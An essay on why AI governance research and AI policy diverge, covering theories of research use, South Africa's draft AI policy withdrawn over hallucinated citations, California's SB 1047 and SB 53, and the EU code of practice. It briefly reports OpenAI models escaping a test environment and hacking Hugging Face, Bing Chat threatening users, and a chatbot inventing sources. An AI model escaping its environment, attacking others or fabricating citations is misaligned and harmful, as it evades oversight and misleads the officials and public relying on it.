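# The Gap Between AI Governance Research and AI Policy, and What It Means for Democratic Control

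## What the gap is, how it is explained and how it is measured

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, public bodies and company practices through which societies direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. Lawyers, computer scientists, economists and philosophers study it at universities, think tanks and AI companies. *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) found a substantial increase in policy documents about AI since 2018, led by the United States, the European Union and intergovernmental organisations.

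Many governments sought researchers' help by convening expert panels, opening drafts to public comment and hiring academics. Much of the advice still never became law, and some of what did has changed little in practice. The theory-practice gap is the difference between what research on AI governance recommends and what governments enact, enforce and can correct.

A gap between research and policy is not necessarily a failure, because researchers disagree about what to recommend. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) describes a field split between people who study existing harms, such as biased software in policing, and people who worry about catastrophes from future systems. A government that follows one group's recommendations moves further from the other's. A legislature may also understand a recommendation and reject it, which is a decision voters elect it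 to make.

### The four links

Four steps connect a research finding to a change in how anyone deploys an AI system, and any step can succeed while the next one fails.

Uptake means that research reaches the people who decide. The drafters of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sorted uses of AI by level of risk. Allen and colleagues trace risk frameworks of this kind to older rules for experiments on human subjects, so an idea from research ethics had reached the drafters.

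Enactment means the idea becomes a rule. Under the AI Act, software that scans CVs and ranks job applicants counts as high-risk and must meet specific legal requirements.

Implementation means that people follow the rule and somebody enforces it. For the CV scanner, the vendor has to do the required checks, and an authority needs enough engineers to notice if the vendor skips them.

Correction means that voters, their representatives or the people affected can contest and reverse the result. A rejected applicant must be able to learn that software did the ranking, find somewhere to complain and get the decision changed. A parliament must be able to amend the list of high-risk uses when experience shows that it is wrong.

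### Taking part and staying in control

A pluralist process is policymaking that deliberately includes several disciplines and interests, such as academics, companies, civil society and citizens. One argument for it is that participants contribute different knowledge. An engineer knows what a test can detect, while a benefit claimant knows what happens when the test is wrong. Another argument is legitimacy, since supporters expect people to accept a rule more readily if they had a say in it. The term doesn't specify who makes the decision or whether participants are heard equally, and a company with forty policy staff can attend many more meetings than a tenants' association.

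Democratic control is the ability of a public and its elected representatives to know how organisations are deploying AI, make decisions about its use, and enforce and reverse those decisions. A country can consult many different groups and still have very little control if nobody enforces any of the documents that result. A parliament can also exercise control without consulting anyone, for example by banning an AI system.

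Democratic sustainability is whether democratic institutions keep that ability through changes of government and technology. The fullest argument for treating it as part of AI policy comes from Allen and colleagues, who work with a Harvard group on democratic reform. They start from the premise that technology should advance human flourishing, which they argue requires autonomy. In their account, autonomy includes both protection from interference and the "positive liberties" of voting, standing for office and otherwise shaping the rules one lives under. A governance scheme that only protects privacy and prohibits discrimination would therefore leave out a good part of what it should protect. They add that autonomy needs a material basis, meaning a place in the productive economy, and they call their position power-sharing liberalism.

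From this they derive six tasks for any government. Five are fairly familiar: mitigate harm, keep human mastery over new capabilities, block bad actors, steer technology toward public goods, and build a skilled public workforce. The remaining task is "investing in the sustainability of democratic steering capacity". They argue that the other tasks shift authority over technology from private firms to public agencies, and that unless a self-governing public steers those agencies, the shift only replaces one unaccountable decision-maker with another.

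The paper therefore makes some recommendations that look out of place in work on AI: ranked-choice or approval voting, non-partisan primaries, civic education, and public and philanthropic money for digital tools that improve representation. The later journal version, *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025), contains 17 recommendations and keeps the call for investment in "the sustainability of democracy itself". Allen and colleagues also fault President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which in their reading dealt with risks to individuals and the economy but overlooked risks to democratic stability.

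Allen and colleagues make a stronger case for the need for reform than for their proposed remedies. They suggest that new voting systems might discourage negative campaigning, but they don't identify any country where changing the voting system led to better decisions about technology. Electoral reform also tends to take many years, while AI systems change within months. Neither objection weakens their diagnosis, because giving an agency more power over AI does little for democratic control if the public cannot steer that agency.

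### Five explanations for the gap

Scholars have offered at least five explanations for why research and policy stay apart. They compete, because each implies a different repair.

Nathan Caplan, an American social scientist, gave the communication explanation its standard form in 1979. Drawing on interviews with about two hundred senior officials in the US federal government, he argued that researchers and policymakers form "two communities" with different values, rewards and languages. Researchers earn their reputations through original and careful work that may take three years, while officials may need a usable answer within days. People who hold this view want more translation between the two groups, through fellowships that place scientists in government, short briefs in plain words, and organisations dedicated to the task. The explanation has difficulty accounting for officials who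 read and understand a brief but still do something else.

Those who explain the gap in terms of power don't find that official puzzling. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries seek out regulation and shape it to their own benefit, which later writers call capture. This happens because the stakes differ. A firm has a strong reason to hire lobbyists to fight a rule that would cost it $100 million, but people have little reason to write a letter supporting a rule that would save them one dollar each, even if there are 100 million of them. AI adds an imbalance of knowledge, since the companies hold the models, the data and most of the computing power. Allen and colleagues therefore want governments to buy their own computing capacity, so that officials can evaluate systems independently.

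Capture is easy to allege, because critics can claim that firms wrote any law they support and blocked any failed law they opposed. In a 2014 volume they edited on the subject, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore asked for stricter proof. An accuser should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry acted to cause that shift. Few accusations of capture in the AI debate meet all three requirements.

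Technologists tend to explain the gap by speed, an explanation that contains two separate claims. The first is that technology changes faster than legislatures can write laws, which is known as the "pacing problem", a phrase associated with the legal scholar Gary Marchant. The second, older and more troubling, is a dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, firms, workers and customers have come to depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because it would still be legislating before the harm was known. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that remain easy to reverse, which amounts to a case for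 the correction link. Legislatures sometimes move very fast when they want to, which counts against both claims, so slowness may itself need explaining.

The state-capacity explanation is that governments pass rules and then lack the staff, skill, money or legal power to carry them out. The classic example is Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's 1973 study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, which delivered little even though it met little opposition. They counted some 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. If each agreement independently has a 99% chance of coming through, the chance that all 70 do is 0.99 to the power of 70, or about 49%. At 95% each, it falls below 3%. (This calculation assumes no second attempts, but real officials do try again.) In AI, governments are often short of people. Allen and colleagues write that their own recommendations depend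 on many more engineers, scientists and ethicists entering public service. The weakness of this explanation is that capacity is partly a choice. A legislature that creates a duty but funds no inspectors may have got what it wanted, in which case the explanation is again power.

Finally, some scholars think the other accounts treat a disagreement about values as a problem with evidence. Roger Pielke, in *The Honest Broker* (2007), contrasts people in a room with a tornado approaching and the same people debating abortion. Everyone wants to survive the tornado, so information about its path largely settles what to do, but no amount of data will bring them to agree about abortion. Paul Cairney, in *The Politics of Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2016), similarly distinguishes uncertainty, which more evidence can reduce, from ambiguity, where people disagree about what the problem is. For example,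 people may disagree about whether automated welfare screening is a question of fraud, cost or dignity. Research can inform each of these framings but cannot determine which one to adopt.

Allen and colleagues resist this conclusion for at least one AI dispute. They call the choice between present harms and future catastrophes a false dichotomy and treat it as an organisational problem, which governments can solve by giving present harms to existing agencies and emerging capabilities to a new body. That seems partly right, since separate bodies let a government work on both. But somebody still has to decide how much money and legislative time each gets, and that decision raises the same disagreement about values.

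The five explanations expect the chain to break in different places, which is what allows actual cases to test them.

| Explanation | Where it expects the break | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Uptake | Officials understood the advice and rejected it |
| Power | Enactment, or implementation starved of funds | A costly rule passed over the industry's opposition, and regulators enforced it |
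| Speed | Enactment | The same gap appears where the technology is old and stable |
| State capacity | Implementation | A well-staffed agency with clear powers left the rule unenforced |
| Values | Enactment | Opponents came to agree once better evidence arrived |

### What it means to use research

Whether research has reached policy depends on what counts as using it. Carol Weiss, the American sociologist whose work in the 1970s shaped this field, showed that "use" has several meanings, which later writers commonly sort into three. Instrumental use, the kind researchers hope for, occurs when a study changes a particular decision. Conceptual use occurs more slowly, as ideas shape how officials think until they treat "high-risk use", for example, as an ordinary category and could not name the paper it came from. Weiss thought this gradual "enlightenment" was more common than direct application.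 Symbolic use means citing research to support a position already settled on other grounds, or commissioning a study to appear active.

Weiss tolerated the use of research as political ammunition, provided that all sides had access to it and nobody distorted it. An advocate who cites a sound study out of self-interest still brings useful evidence into the debate.

Timing also matters. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that problems, proposals and political conditions develop separately, and that a proposal gets its chance when an event temporarily brings them together. He called this period a policy window. Researchers who have a finished proposal at that moment may see it enacted, but a year later it may interest nobody.

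### Counting citations

Most attempts to measure how much policy draws on research count the references in policy documents. The main source is Overton, a database that collects these documents from governments, intergovernmental bodies and think tanks and extracts the works they cite. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined about 17.5 million documents in Overton. Only 7.7% of them, roughly 1.3 million, cited scholarly work, while 10.6% cited other policy documents.

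Murat and colleagues found that the presence of references varied a great deal by country, language, year, topic and type of source, and they warn of biases in coverage. The low figure therefore does not prove that 92% of policy ignores research. It combines documents whose writers used no research with documents that never carry references, whatever their writers have read. It may also include documents whose references the software missed.

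For AI, Cabral and Salles-Filho used Overton to find which papers policy documents cite. The cited papers came mostly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The United States was central to producing and funding this research, with other rich countries and China also prominent. A government elsewhere that wants evidence about AI in its own courts, clinics or labour market therefore draws on a literature written mostly about other places.

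A second line of work concerns who cites the research. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, collected 424,199 references to 191,244 papers. The references came from US congressional reports and hearings between 1995 and early 2021, and from 121 think tanks with a known political leaning. Of the papers with at least two policy citations, 6.70% were bipartisan, meaning that sources on both the left and the right had cited them. Furnas and Wang estimated that the share would have been 14.08% if party made no difference, by shuffling the party labels at random while keeping the volume of citations the same.

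The shortfall varied by field. Economics reached about half of its expected rate, while computer science and the humanities reached only 20 to 25%. If the computer science figure carries over to AI, the two parties share hardly any technical literature on it. It may not carry over, because computer science includes everything from databases to chip design, much AI governance research appears in law and political science, and the congressional record that Furnas and Wang used stops before ChatGPT existed. They also assigned each committee document to the party that held the chamber, so a paper that a minority member brought to a hearing counts for the majority.

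Think-tank documents that cited bipartisan science, meaning papers cited by both parties, received 36.9% more policy citations than those that cited only partisan science, after adjustment for topic, year, think tank and number of references. Furnas and Wang make no causal claim. Strong evidence might persuade both parties, or both might cite papers that are already famous.

Citation counts cannot distinguish between Weiss's uses of research. A reference looks the same whether the official changed course because of the paper, skimmed the abstract or added the title just before publication. Two parties may cite the same paper for opposite purposes, as Furnas and Wang point out. The counts also miss most conceptual use, as well as phone calls to professors and decisions to hire them. Citations measure only uptake, so a heavily cited paper may have led to no law, or to a law that nobody enforces.

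### South Africa's fictitious sources

South Africa provided an unusually clear example of symbolic use in 2026. On 10 April, with Cabinet's approval, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national AI policy for public comment until 10 June. The draft proposed an AI ethics board, an AI safety institute and an insurance fund to compensate people harmed by AI. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) quotes the department calling the draft "a point of departure", with extensive consultation of experts and interest groups to follow.

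The draft AI policy lasted sixteen days. Journalists at the newspaper News24 checked its reference list and found citations to articles that did not exist, some attributed to real journals and at least one to a journal that does not appear to exist either. News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) includes denials from the managing editors of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* and the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*. A "hallucination" is a plausible falsehood generated by a language model, and invented citations are a well-known kind.

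Accounts of the number of false references differ. News24 checked all 67 references and reported that "at least six" were made up, but said it could not establish the exact number. Two later articles, Mzekandaba's *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (2026) and ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), turned this minimum into a maximum, "as many as six". The minister confirmed "various fictitious sources" but gave no figure. The first-hand evidence supports a count of at least six of 67, or about one in eleven.

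The department at first said that "minor referencing discrepancies" had not affected the substance of the draft. On 26 April, however, the minister, Solly Malatsi, said that the failure had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), a report by the government news agency SAnews. He said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

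On 26 May, a parliamentary committee questioned the minister and senior officials. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* gives the fullest account. Two officials, by then on precautionary suspension, had acknowledged using ChatGPT during editing and had not disclosed it at the time. The department's director-general also pointed to a Chilean document, translated from Spanish, as the origin of the references. When the committee's chairperson asked whether the false references had in fact come from Chile, the director-general would not confirm it and said the investigation was still under way. Malatsi conceded "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". When asked whether the government had the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field, the minister replied, "The truth of the matter is we don't."

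The episode is useful because the six papers do not exist, so the references to them could only have been decoration. With a genuine reference, an outsider can rarely tell whether the drafters relied on it or used it as decoration. The six references fail even Weiss's lenient test for political ammunition, since nobody on any side could look them up. "Decoration" describes what they did in the document better than it describes anyone's intentions, because carelessness explains the facts as well as deceit does. The label also does not apply to the whole draft. The department said that it had worked on the text since 2024 with research, expert input and industry engagement, and some entries on the list were submissions to a government inquiry.

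The five invented articles that News24 printed all concern AI in South Africa or in Africa more widely, including its regulation, legal framework, ethics and effect on social justice. Five examples prove little, but these are the kind of local studies that a literature centred on the United States is least likely to contain. If the chatbot had supplied six real papers that nobody in the department had read, the draft would probably still be open for comment or on its way to Cabinet, and the papers would appear in a citation count as six cases of uptake.

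The repair is partly symbolic too. Malatsi appointed seven unpaid experts, led by the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, to advise the department, which does the drafting. According to Mzekandaba, one of their duties is to recommend verified sources "to replace fictitious citations". Finding real papers for positions that the department adopted without them would again be symbolic use. But the experts may also name sections that need revision or removal, and they give a final opinion on whether the new draft reflects their advice.

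The timetable has since slipped. In May the department planned to take a revised draft to Cabinet in November and December and publish it for comment in January 2027. By September, Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, reported a commitment to put it before Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March 2027. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, reported at the end of October that the public will not see the draft until Cabinet approves it for comment. According to *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026), officials did not brief members of Parliament on the redraft in November, and the members were by then considering a dedicated AI Act.

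## California: from a vetoed bill to an expert report to a law

California is a good place to follow research through all four links because the advice it received on AI came from papers and named scholars, and a legislative committee recorded what became of most of it. The state is also home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, according to Governor Gavin Newsom in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025).

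### SB 1047 and the veto

In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic senator from San Francisco. It covered frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which it identified as those that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), later summarised the vetoed bill's requirements. Before training a model, a developer would need cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and it could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would check compliance. A new Board of Frontier Models would set the auditing standards and update the definition of a covered model. If a model caused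 death, injury or certain other harms, the first penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or roughly $10 million for a model at the threshold.

Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom about the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a bill covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

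Newsom's objection about evidence shaped what followed. He wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted, but that it "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning roughly a study of where the technology and its risks are heading. In the same veto message, he warned against waiting for a major catastrophe before acting, so he was not simply asking for delay.

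### Who wrote the report, and who set its question

Newsom asked three people for that analysis: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their working group published its final report in June 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists 23 authors, all from Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie. Another 24 experts reviewed the draft. The authors included computer scientists, lawyers and policy scholars but nobody from a trade union or a consumer group, so the process was much more diverse in its disciplines than in the interests it represented.

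The group put its draft online on 18 March 2025 and took comments until 8 April through a form with five optional questions. It received just over 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Newsom called this "robust public participation", but in a state of 39 million people it looks more like a consultation of specialists. The group summarised the comments without attribution, so outsiders cannot tell whose suggestions it accepted, except where respondents published their own comments.

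The final version added new evidence of risk, a discussion of the constitutional limits on compelled disclosure, and sharper criticism of rules that depend on computing power alone. It kept the comparisons with the tobacco and oil industries, despite objections that AI companies are more open about safety. Several commenters doubted that the state had the expertise to regulate AI at all. The authors classified those comments as outside their scope, but warned that an incident-reporting system needs staff to read the reports.

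The choice of scope probably mattered more than any of these edits. The authors left out AI's effects on work and the environmental impact of data centres, citing their "understanding of Governor Newsom's request". By their own account, he had asked for help with the "deployment, use, and governance of generative AI", which could have included both. The legislature was considering about 30 AI bills at the time, according to CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom. A report on frontier models was of little use for these bills, some of which dealt with energy rates and one of which would have made businesses disclose when AI takes important decisions about people's lives.

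Jonathan Mehta Stein, chair of the advocacy group California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained that the draft mostly recommended that the state wait and see. He thought this could stall bills on harms that researchers had already documented. The draft's narrow scope also left Newsom's point about high-risk uses largely unexplored.

### How much evidence is enough

Newsom's demand for empirical evidence was part of a wider dispute among researchers about "evidence-based" AI policy.

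The argument for waiting is that a rule aimed at risks nobody has measured may miss the real ones, burden useful work and be hard to repeal. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani, later a lead writer of the California report, and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments pursue "highly committal policy". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe mean little because there are no past data to calibrate them. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist, wanted regulators to establish the marginal risk first, meaning the danger that AI adds to that of existing computer systems.

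Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collected these positions in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* to answer them. They agree that policy needs evidence but object that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an explanation. A legislature that waits for evidence therefore relies partly on the companies it might regulate to supply it. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented failure before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

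The three also argue from history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". They print both passages beside one from the congressional letter against SB 1047, black out the topics, and invite readers to guess which is which.

They also report that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. Of those five, Li co-led the California report, Percy Liang was a senior adviser on it and Ion Stoica reviewed it. The report lists only their university posts. Readers of a document about transparency might have expected it to mention the company ties. Such ties don't prove influence, and the report recommended disclosure rules that trade associations later resisted.

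The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks. By 1965, epidemiologists had been linking smoking to lung cancer for fifteen years, so the industry was disputing evidence that already existed. In 2024, the evidence that AI models could cause mass casualties consisted mostly of forecasts and laboratory tests. The argument about who holds the data is stronger because it applies even if everyone involved is honest.

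Casper and colleagues therefore propose that the first rules should produce evidence. Governments would first make developers document, test and disclose, then use the results to decide whether stricter rules, such as limits on what developers may build, are justified. This proposal was closer to the opposing camp's position than the rhetoric suggests, since the 2024 article had also called for incident reporting and evaluation, though it gave regulators no particular role in either.

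Bommasani and colleagues adopted the idea of "evidence-generating" policy in the California report and cited Casper's paper for it, whereas South Africa's draft cited invented references. They also stretched the governor's word "empirical" to include simulations, historical cases and theory, noting that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. They called their approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies describe their own safety practices and outsiders get the means to check them.

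### From recommendations to statute

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first contained little more than whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the final report, he added disclosure and incident-reporting duties. According to his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, these drew on the report's recommendations. A week later, the Assembly committee's analysis described further additions from the report, including annual independent audits that would not begin until 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow.

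Legislators made most of the cuts in amendments on 5 September. In its September analysis, the committee wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and listed what legislators had removed or narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

| Subject | The report's advice | The bill in July 2025 | The law as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
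| Safety frameworks | Publish safety and security practices and pre-release tests | Publish a detailed protocol and all risk assessments, including those for internal use | Publish a framework and summaries; internal-use summaries go to the state in confidence | Enacted, with less detail |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users; start narrow, then review | Report within 15 days; loss of control counts if it harms people or property | Same deadline; loss of control counts only if it kills or injures | Enacted, weakened in September |
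| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of lawful dangers; weigh covering contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents | Enacted, weakened in September |
| Third-party evaluation | Independent assessment, and legal protection for outside researchers | Annual audits from 2030 | Developers disclose how far they use outside evaluators | Audits dropped in September; researcher protection not enacted |
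| Who is covered | Avoid relying on computing power alone or on company size; keep thresholds easy to update | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in revenue; Attorney General can update | 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue; a state department can only advise changes | Enacted partly against the advice |

The audits were the main means of verification, and without them the law relies mostly on trust. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

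Some of the report's advice was never debated. In an earlier transparency index by the report's researchers, developers scored lowest on disclosing how people use their models once released, averaging 15%. SB 53 does not require them to publish such data.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing which whistleblowers qualify for protection. "Illusion" slightly overstates the problem, because California's general labour law already protects employees who report a violation of law. But it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, a weakness Bommasani and colleagues had identified in existing protections. SB 53 does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports such a danger, or a contractor who reports one found while testing a model.

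Opponents also used the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted its warning against thresholds based on company size, which the report illustrated with DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model. They quoted it accurately, so this was the kind of political ammunition that Weiss tolerated.

Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet he signed a law whose main duties fall only on companies with over $500 million in revenue. By then there was more evidence of risk, including a test cited in the report on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The bill had also become much milder since the veto, with no power to block a release, no new board and far smaller penalties. We cannot tell from the sequence alone which change led Newsom to sign. But if a lack of evidence had been the main obstacle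 in 2024, one would expect more evidence to support a stronger bill, and the bill he signed was weaker.

The committee's account is also evidence about regulatory capture, for which Carpenter and Moss proposed a strict test. It shows that legislators moved the bill toward the industry's position in response to objections, many of them from industry. It doesn't establish what the public interest required, since the report itself had recommended a narrow start for incident reporting and there were few qualified auditors. The industry was also not united, as Anthropic, one of the developers the law covers, supported the bill.

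### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had presented it as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. The law's first serious test was an event that no one was required to report.

In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Legislators had foreseen that a model might carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, but the law counts such an attack as a catastrophic risk only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone.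 The bill's July version also covered damage to "rights in money or property", so it might have applied here. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) had pointed out the narrowing for hacking incidents when Newsom signed the bill.

As a result, a law meant to gather evidence missed some of the most relevant evidence of its first year. The working group had advised starting narrow, but it also called for frequent review and suggested letting agencies widen the criteria themselves. Legislators kept the narrow start but did not give agencies that power. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of models and developers every year, but not the definition of an incident.

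Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. He has a point about reporting, because SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It is unclear whether the bill's safety requirements would have prevented the escape.

The incident changed OpenAI's position on the law. The company had opposed it, but in August asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. That month, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state can therefore investigate an incident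 that its AI safety law doesn't cover, but it has to learn of the incident some other way.

Little else about the first year is public. The Office of Emergency Services, the disaster agency that receives incident reports, is due to produce its first anonymised summary of them in January 2027. The Attorney General is due to produce a similar summary of whistleblower reports that month.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a critical first step. But they say California still has to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, both of which the September amendments had weakened. Their lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report. According to the contributor notes, co-writer Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean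 Ball, an adviser on the 2026 report, has joined OpenAI.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have since passed laws that share SB 53's core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that large developers will have 72 hours under it to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's bill also became milder before it was enacted. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final law caps them at $1 million.

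Illinois went further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Large developers must undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois enacted the provision that California had dropped, with a start date two years earlier than California had planned. Its legislators evidently did not consider the shortage of auditors decisive, but whether they were right won't be known until the first audits.

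California policymakers took up the experts' advice and enacted a weaker version of it. As implemented, the law missed its first major incident, and efforts to correct this have so far led to an investigation and calls to amend the law.

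## The European Union: a code for AI models written with a thousand participants

California's legislators had a research report before they had a law, whereas the European Union enacted binding duties for AI models in 2024 and then asked researchers to work out what those duties meant in practice.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 without rules for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added a chapter on these models. It requires every provider to document its model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. If a model poses "systemic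 risk", its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

### Why the details went into a code

The Act calls for "state-of-the-art" measures without listing them. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, explain this vagueness as deliberate. A specific rule about AI models might be obsolete before it applied, while a vague one leaves companies unsure how to comply. EU legislators usually deal with this by writing a broad law and leaving the detail to European standards bodies. But standards take years, and the duties were to apply from 2 August 2025. Article 56 of the Act therefore provided for a quicker substitute, a code of practice due by 2 May 2025.

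Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, give a less flattering history in their 2025 investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*. By their account, negotiators watered down most of the binding duties for these models during a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023, and left important safeguards for fundamental rights and copyright to the code. Both histories can be true, since legislators may put off the details both because they are short of time and because they disagree.

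Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties behind it whether or not they sign. A company that refuses has to show in some other way that it complies, and Soder and Prović expect regulators to look harder at companies that refuse, so signing mostly saves trouble. Making the code voluntary also gave the largest companies some bargaining power over the text, because the code would have been of little use if none of them had signed.

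### Thirteen chairs and four drafts

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, called for participants in July 2024 and held an online opening session on 30 September. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text, so research reached it directly through the researchers who drafted it. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Rishi Bommasani and Marta Ziosi, both familiar from the Californian debate.

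The chairs divided the work among four groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. After each draft, participants could comment in a meeting or send written comments within two weeks. The second draft came out on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. The final text was due in May, but the Commission published it on 10 July.

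Sources differ on how many took part. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a figure of nearly 1,000. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, gives nearly 1,400 for the first round of drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory counts organisations instead and gives a total of almost 400.

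### What changed between the drafts

One of the sharpest disputes was over the chairs' list of risks. The second draft required providers to assess "systemic risks", such as a loss of human oversight or large-scale illegal discrimination, but made a further list of "additional risks for consideration" optional. Google and Microsoft each sent confidential papers to member states' governments asking for discrimination to become optional too. Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw the papers, reports that the two companies used identical wording. The chairs made discrimination optional in the third draft.

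The matching words suggest that the companies coordinated, and the sequence fits the charge that their lobbying worked. But the chairs could also point to a legal reason. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software also discriminates. This reason is only partly convincing, because the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights.

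The final version names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, using an appendix that includes fundamental rights among the types to consider. The company therefore largely decides whether discrimination gets a full assessment. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* welcomes the final text's mention of "democratic processes" but criticises the text for naming no concrete threats to elections.

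Businesses were divided over copyright. In the early drafts, providers were to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft reduced the duty to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and the final version has no measure on such datasets.

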